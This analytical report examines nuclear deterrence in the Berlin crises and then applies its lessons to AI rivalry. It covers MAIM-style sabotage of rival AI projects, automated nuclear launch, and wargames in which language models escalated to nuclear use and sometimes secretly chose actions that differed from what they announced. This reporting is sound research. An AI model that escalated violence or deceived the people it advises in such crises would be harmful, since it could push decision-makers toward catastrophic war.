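Berlin is one of only two clear defeats for the superior side, and only because the database treats the Wall as a Soviet victory. If a researcher labelled 1961 an American victory, the superior side's record would change from 10–2 to 11–1. With so few crises, a couple of debatable labels can noticeably change the result. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, checked Kroenig's data and found his result extremely sensitive to such choices and to the statistical model. They also corrected some coding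 errors and concluded that he had been too confident.

In their own study of more than 200 compellent threats, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that countries with nuclear weapons got their way about 20% of the time, compared with more than 30% for countries without them. They argue that nuclear weapons are a poor tool for seizing territory, and that few demands are worth the international backlash that would follow a nuclear attack. Their argument fits Khrushchev's problem well, since he could not have dropped a hydrogen bomb on West Berlin without destroying East Berlin.

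A reader's comment below their article quotes Kroenig's objection that their data also made countries with weaker conventional forces look more successful at making threats, which he took as a sign that something was wrong with the data. The more important limitation for Berlin is that the data exclude deterrent threats. The results may help explain why Khrushchev's demands failed, but they cannot show whether the American promise to defend the city worked.

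Gavin (2014), in *What We Do, and Why it Matters*, thinks this whole approach is wrong for the subject. He calls the standoff of 1958 to 1962 the most dangerous nuclear crisis in history and says these theories should have explained it easily. He is not interested in the average crisis, because the rare one that might end in nuclear war matters far more. He adds that observers may disagree about who won such a confrontation, and that the answer may look different years later.

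His last point applies well to the Wall. In 1961 it looked like a Soviet success, but for the next 28 years it was an embarrassing reminder that the GDR had to lock its people in.

Bell and Macdonald (2019) argue in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* that the studies disagree partly because nuclear crises work in several different ways, so the result depends heavily on which crises a researcher includes and how he codes them. In *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2019), Green and Long accept the basic point and agree that it makes an average effect across all crises hard to interpret.

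### Newer studies

*Threading the Needle* addresses the narrower question of when a nuclear power can get its way by threatening a limited conventional victory. According to its theory, the challenger needs a military option that can succeed without setting off a larger war, and nuclear forces that can survive an attack and hit back, so that its opponent does not dare escalate. Only 5 of the 13 threats in the study worked, and the challenger met both conditions in all five.

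By this account, the Soviet Union had a workable conventional option in Berlin but a weak ability to retaliate against the United States. It therefore had to take American threats of escalation seriously, and its demands failed. One piece of evidence for a conventional threat is Khrushchev's warning to McCloy that he could field 150 to 200 divisions if the West mobilised.

This account gives American superiority a smaller role than Kroenig does. It was enough that Soviet leaders felt vulnerable, even if American leaders did not feel bold. But Vasquez and Owsiak say that by the time of the crises both sides could survive a first strike and retaliate. The disagreement is partly about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Kaysen's figures suggest that an American first strike might have left the Soviets with very few weapons that could reach the United States, though the Soviets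 could still have destroyed much of Western Europe.

The theory also leaves out the cleverest part of Khrushchev's plan, which was to make the West be the first to use force. He mainly threatened to let East Germans stamp the papers of Allied traffic to West Berlin. His 200 divisions would have mattered only after the West had used force.

Vasquez and Owsiak argue that nuclear weapons did not deter Khrushchev from starting the crisis or stop Kennedy from considering nuclear war, but that the possibility of such a war made both men more prudent. That seems right, but it is hard to tell how much of their prudence came from nuclear weapons. Both had lived through the Second World War and had good reason to fear even a conventional war in Germany.

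*Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026), the latest argument against the value of nuclear superiority, covers the Cuban missile crisis, the 1969 Chinese-Soviet border conflict, the 1973 Middle East war and the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan, but not Berlin. Preble and Ruiz argue that leaders in these crises found superiority irrelevant at best and dangerous at worst, and that a country needs only enough surviving weapons to retaliate. Reviewers of Kroenig's book in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable-10-25* raised similar doubts, noting that China was willing to take risks against a much stronger Soviet Union in 1969.

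But Preble and Ruiz argue only about deterring a nuclear attack on one's own country, and they admit that extended deterrence, which the United States was attempting in Berlin, is much harder. Even if they are right, their argument does not settle whether superiority helped there.

### The crises that never happened

All these studies suffer from a selection effect. Researchers can count only the challenges that took place, but successful deterrence prevents challenges. Suppose Soviet leaders considered ten moves against West Berlin and fear of war stopped eight. A historian who studied only the crises would find the two moves that went ahead and might conclude that deterrence had failed every time.

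Selection can also distort studies of demands. If a nuclear power's weaker neighbours give in before it has to threaten them, the data omit its easiest successes and include only the harder demands. A success rate of 20% may therefore make nuclear weapons look less useful than they are. But researchers cannot simply assume that many successes went unrecorded, because a country that nobody ever wanted to attack would also have a perfect record of avoiding attack.

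The Soviet Union wanted to change West Berlin's status, so the absence of a blockade is stronger evidence that the nuclear threats worked than it would be in a place that no one was challenging. But Berlin was unusual because the Western garrison was surrounded and the Soviet Union had an urgent refugee problem that it could solve by closing the border, without infringing Western rights. A threat that protected West Berlin might not protect a place where the challenger had no such alternative.

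Nuclear weapons may also have helped to cause the crisis. Lebow and Stein, in *Deterrence and the Cold War*, describe a long argument between people who think the American arsenal restrained the Soviet Union and critics who see nuclear weapons as a root cause of the conflict. In December 1957 NATO decided to station medium-range missiles in Europe, possibly including West Germany, with the warheads under American control. George and Smoke think this made Khrushchev more determined to act over Berlin, although nobody can say by how much. Anyone comparing these events with a world without nuclear weapons would have to remove this provocation as well as the deterrent.

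### Did Khrushchev lose credibility?

Eisenhower and Kennedy thought that a retreat from Berlin would make allies and enemies doubt American promises everywhere. This idea can be tested against Khrushchev's behaviour, because he set two deadlines and let both pass.

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined British and American records and found that Western leaders did not take Khrushchev less seriously after he backed down from his first ultimatum. His threats became more believable to them between 1958 and 1961 because they thought Soviet nuclear strength was growing. Press concluded that leaders judge a threat mainly by the opponent's present power and interests, and pay little attention to whether he has backed down before. Kennedy's reaction in 1961 fits this conclusion, since he built up his forces in response to the second ultimatum instead of dismissing it as a repeat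 of the first.

Other evidence from the crisis suggests the opposite. Eisenhower expected Khrushchev to back down in 1959 partly because communist governments had done so in earlier crises. According to Gould, Robert Kennedy heard that Khrushchev thought President Kennedy did not have the guts for a war over Berlin, and asked Bolshakov to tell Khrushchev he was wrong. Both the CIA in June 1961 and Burlatsky years later thought Khrushchev's opinion of the Americans had risen with experience.

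Press's test also has a weakness. Soviet power grew as Khrushchev's retreats accumulated, and that growth may have hidden some damage to his reputation. Western leaders may also have prepared for the worst without quite expecting it, as people do when they buy fire insurance.

If Press is right, the United States would have lost less by leaving Berlin than its presidents feared, and they risked nuclear war partly because of a mistaken theory. But the mistake may have helped them deter Khrushchev, because presidents who believed that their whole alliance depended on the city were more likely to fight for it.

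### How much the threats explain

The evidence best supports the view that Khrushchev held back from closing the access routes largely because he feared a fight there could become a nuclear war. He had the soldiers to close the roads, and he wanted the GDR to control those routes. His private estimates, his early retreat in 1959 and his choice of a wall on his own side all suggest that he was trying to stay well away from a shooting war with the United States.

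It is less clear that the presidents' particular threats made much difference. Khrushchev began to retreat before Eisenhower's firmest speeches, and he doubted that Kennedy would choose nuclear war. He worried more that a clash might get out of control. The Western troops in the city, the American promise to defend it and the weapons behind that promise created this danger even when no president was making threats. The American lead in weapons may have added to his caution, but nobody has found a Soviet decision on Berlin that clearly depended on it.

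The stakes explain why Khrushchev got some of what he wanted. He gave way on access to West Berlin, which Western leaders had publicly committed themselves to defending. He cared more than they did about stopping the refugees, and they let him build the Wall. This argument would be circular if the only evidence of who cared more were who won. But Kennedy announced what he would fight for on 25 July 1961, before the border closed, so at least the evidence about Western stakes came before the result.

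### What Soviet records could settle

In a roundtable on a collection of Trachtenberg's Cold War essays (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*), two reviewers doubted that enough documents were available to support many of the arguments with great confidence. Historians of Berlin have the brief Presidium notes, records of many of Khrushchev's conversations with foreigners and much of his correspondence with Ulbricht, but the Soviet military and intelligence archives are still largely closed.

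The most useful discovery would be a full record of how Khrushchev decided, in the weeks before 17 October 1961, to drop the deadline. If he and his colleagues talked mainly about trade, or said that the Wall had made the treaty less urgent, the nuclear explanation would be much weaker. Intelligence reports from September and early October could show whether he already knew that the Americans had counted his missiles, or had learned how NATO planned to respond to a blocked road.

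Soviet General Staff papers could help show whether Khrushchev was bluffing. If he meant to hand over the checkpoints in December 1961, somebody must have drafted orders for the officers there on when to leave and what to do if an American convoy drove through the barrier.

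## Which lessons carry over to conflict in an age of advanced AI?

Writers on artificial intelligence often borrow from the history of nuclear deterrence, but they rarely mention Berlin. They focus mostly on competition between the United States and China, which many people call an arms race. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject that label for the competition as a whole, because AI has many uses besides weapons.

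The historian Niall Ferguson comes closest to discussing the Berlin crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s, though his example is Cuba. He thinks China may fear an American cyberattack while the United States leads in AI, and may therefore move first against Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Citing the analyst Eyck Freymann, he suggests that China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to resist, without needing to invade or blockade the island.

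This is very like the East German stamp, though Ferguson does not draw the parallel. The United States would have to either accept Chinese authority over Taiwan's trade or use force over paperwork. The other comparisons with Berlin below are also this report's additions to what the writers on AI argue.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

The best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. It starts from the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that built one might dominate every other state or, if it lost control of the AI, endanger everyone. Either prospect would give rivals reason to stop the project, and a government that expected them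 to succeed would have less reason to begin. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear "mutual assured destruction".

The main worry in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. The paper describes a scenario with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of AI progress would take a year.

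A rival could respond in stages, first spying on the project and then secretly corrupting its data or software. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the data centre, or threaten something unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these stages to each other in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

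The strongest argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that governments may sabotage rivals' AI projects with or without a theory, and shared expectations would make this safer. Large data centres are easy to attack. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and spies or hackers could still get in. A government with good hackers would therefore have several options short of war, which the Western powers badly lacked when defending their road access to Berlin.

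Secret sabotage is a poor way to send a warning. If a training run keeps failing for no obvious reason, the company may hire better engineers instead of giving up.

### Would it stop anyone?

Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation objected that a state that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI project, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 50 units and the project has a 10% chance of escaping sabotage. The expected gain is 5 units, so the attempt makes sense if the state spends less than that on it and the saboteurs do no other damage. To deter the state, rivals would have to make sabotage almost certain to succeed or add some further punishment.

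Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that MAIM could be useful even against a determined state, because the threat would force it to spend money on protection and might steer it towards less dangerous research. They also see MAIM as pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, rather than as a counterpart to nuclear retaliation, so it can work without a punishment afterwards.

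That answer makes the threat more believable but also more dangerous, because somebody would eventually have to carry it out. It also makes MAIM look less like deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies are already planning for a recursion, so a foreign government that told them to stop would be attempting compellence. The West would have had to do the same once East German officials were stamping papers.

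The threat is also hard to believe when it is made against a nuclear power. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They make an exception for recursive self-improvement that is plainly under way, since a government might then risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, to avoid permanent inferiority. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A government would then face the choice Kennedy wanted to escape in 1961, between giving way and launching a very dangerous attack.

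No government has adopted MAIM in its proposed form as declared policy. In July 2026, the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* still treated a credible American framework for AI deterrence as something yet to be developed.

### Five conditions from Berlin

Western deterrence over Berlin had several advantages that an AI rivalry may lack.

| Condition | West Berlin | AI rivalry |
|---|---|---|
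| A line both sides can see | Clear at the edge of the city, vague at the checkpoints | Proposed, but easy to blur |
| Violations that others can observe | Yes | Partly |
| Weeks in which to respond | Yes, usually | Disputed |
| Forces able to retaliate | Yes, though the Soviet force was weaker | Yes, but they also protect the state that is racing |
| An exit the challenger can accept | Yes, after the Wall | Possible, but nobody has built it |

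Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line, but argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact one. They point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and that no rival has tested this threat. Berlin only partly supports their argument. Khrushchev left the Western garrisons alone after Kennedy had promised to defend them, but Soviet pilots kept testing how much interference in the air corridors the West would tolerate.

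A violation in Berlin was easy to notice, because a truck either got through or it didn't. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had cost far less than its American competitors. A government could overlook a breakthrough like this, or mistake a new cloud-computing service for a bid for dominance and attack it. The missile gap is a discouraging precedent, because American estimates of Soviet missile launchers were badly wrong even though launchers are much easier to count than algorithms.

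The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how quickly superintelligence might arrive. *Refining MAIM*, which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a recursion might produce it within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say months or years, and much of their case depends on that longer estimate. Khrushchev gave six months' notice, and even then Eisenhower complained in March 1959 that nobody had decided what to do after a failed probe. A government with only a week would probably have to decide beforehand, and might act on a false alarm.

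The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union could during the Berlin crises. The risk of retaliation discouraged Khrushchev from closing the road to West Berlin. In an AI race, it could also discourage a rival from bombing a data centre, and so protect the state that is trying to change the balance of power.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to describe a deeper difference between a nuclear standoff and an AI race. In a nuclear standoff, a government that waits can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason not to attack. In the model's AI race, a government that waits is no safer, because its rival may build the same dangerous system, so the size of the possible disaster doesn't affect the decision to race. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)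 is meant to change this by giving each side a way to stop the other. If that worked, the model's conclusion would be weaker.

Khrushchev could back down because the Wall had solved his most urgent problem, but a state that gave up a race for superintelligence would still fear that its rival was continuing in secret. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States, if it were far ahead, might convince other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. The measures include diplomacy, writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour, and legal limits on using AI in war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes mutual restraint and assurance in place of threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia, for example, would trust American promises, and they would rely on inspections backed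 by the threat of sabotage. But each government would also need some benefit from stopping, such as the right to keep its ordinary AI services running without fear of attack.

### One research task at a time

Salami tactics would be a serious problem for MAIM even if nobody planned them. A company might first let AI write the code for its experiments, then a few months later let it design the experiments too, and then let it decide which ones to run. The company could truthfully say that its research is not fully autonomous because a human scientist still approves each new model, even if that scientist at first studies the model for several days, later reads only a one-page summary, and finally just clicks a button.

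Suppose a rival government would lose 50 units if the company reached full automation, and 100 in a war. As with the ten slices of Berlin, it would accept up to a 50% risk of war to prevent the whole change, but only a 5% risk to stop one of ten equal steps. If bombing the data centre carried a 20% risk of war, the rival would not do it to stop any single step.

A cyberattack with a 2% risk of war looks better. It carries an expected loss of 2 and would prevent a loss of 5 if it reversed the step. If it has only a one-in-four chance of doing so, it prevents a loss of 1.25 on average, which is less than 2, so it isn't worth the risk.

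AI progress may not come in equal slices, however. Suppose the first nine steps cost the rival 1 each, and the last one, which starts the recursion, costs 41. The rival can safely ignore the first nine, and should accept up to a 41% risk to stop the tenth. But if it cannot tell which step is the last, and gives each a one-in-ten chance, the expected loss from any step is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41 = 5.

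It then accepts only a 5% risk again, even though one of the steps is decisive. Better inspections would help because the rival could learn from them which step mattered, but a clearer threat alone would not help.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied AI and deterrence by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of imaginary rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. One country had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader willing to take risks, rather like the two sides in Berlin.

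In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one without notifying the opponent.

At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

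| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. In one, Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. In the other two, the accident rule turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

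Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents reduced their level of violence after 25% of nuclear moves, and after 18% of those that involved at least tactical nuclear use. No player chose any of the eight options for making a concession, and the most conciliatory move any player made was to return to the starting position.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, usually because it showed restraint while its opponent advanced. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. Testing a model only in calm conditions can miss this behavior. The result is weaker evidence about Khrushchev's deadlines, because he could postpone them, whereas a losing player in Payne's games had no later turn in which to recover or to regret a nuclear attack.

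In one scenario, which tested an alliance guarantee as Berlin did, Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, but one slowly lost territory to the other's salami tactics. The outcome of the same scenario depended on which models were playing.

By contrast, Schelling recalled that officials in the American crisis games of the early 1960s rarely came close to using any nuclear weapon. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne's design also encouraged aggression, because territory decided who was winning and some players were told that their opportunity might not come again. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of its scenario. All three companies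 have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

Payne summarises two earlier studies that had similar results. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. These findings suggest that an official who asks a model for options in a crisis should not assume it shares the usual human reluctance to use nuclear weapons, though they don't show that a government would follow its advice.

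### Finding the hidden missiles

A country can retaliate only if some of its weapons survive an attack, so nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and on moving trucks. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might locate these submarines and trucks, or help to build a missile defence that could stop the few weapons left after a first strike. A country could then plan a small first strike like the one Kaysen planned in 1961, but with much better information about the targets.

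An attacker would need extraordinary accuracy to destroy all of a country's mobile launchers. If the country has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per launcher, it rises to about 90%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes a formula for when a first strike would be worth the risk. If *π* is the chance of complete success, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of attacking, the prize must be worth at least

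[*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*] / *π*.

With damage of 100 and no other losses, the prize would have to be worth about 173 for a first strike to be worthwhile at the lower accuracy, but only about 11 at the higher one. A small improvement in finding launchers could therefore make a first strike look much more attractive.

Real leaders would have good reasons to distrust such a calculation, because they could not test the whole attack in advance and one software error might cause them to overlook dozens of launchers at once. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods even if a superintelligence designed them. They also note that AI might make some nuclear forces harder to destroy. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss a narrower danger, that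 very fast progress in AI could open "windows of vulnerability" before other countries had time to adapt.

A government that believes its missiles are no longer hidden may prepare to fire them at the first warning, even if a first strike against them would fail. It may also want a machine to help it decide quickly.

### Who gives the order?

Rendall and colleagues think automatic launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand", a system meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may also make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. Such threats follow the logic of the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* and carry the same risk of a false alarm.

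When Kennedy asked his generals in the autumn of 1961 how he could control or stop a nuclear attack, he was worried about officers who might act too soon or be unable to stop. A machine would follow its instructions more reliably than some officers, but the instructions would have to cover situations that nobody had foreseen. For example, the standoff between American and Soviet tanks at Checkpoint Charlie in October 1961 began after East German guards stopped an American diplomat on his way to the opera.

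The major powers say they will keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Russia said in its report to a 2026 treaty conference that human judgment plays a decisive role. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls Biden and Xi's pledge an easy one, because leaders were unlikely to hand this decision to AI anyway.

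Keeping human control in practice is harder. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that governments still have no shared definition of human control. A president might keep the final decision but depend on AI to identify an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls a "human in the loop" necessary but "woefully insufficient".

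Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* gives an example of what human judgment can add in a nuclear crisis. During a NATO exercise in 1983, Soviet forces saw the Americans handling dummy warheads and prepared real ones. The American general Leonard Perroots worked out what was happening and advised against responding in kind. Brookings argues that an AI might have chosen war. Nobody can test that claim, but Perroots did have to look beyond the alarming evidence in front of him.

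How much a leader needs AI's speed depends on the kind of crisis. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that a president might have only minutes to decide whether to launch before incoming missiles arrive, but days or weeks in other situations. During the Berlin crises, both sides usually had days or longer. Eisenhower suspended his convoys while he consulted the allies, and Khrushchev took months to abandon each deadline. Neither would have had much use for an AI that could recommend a nuclear response in seconds.
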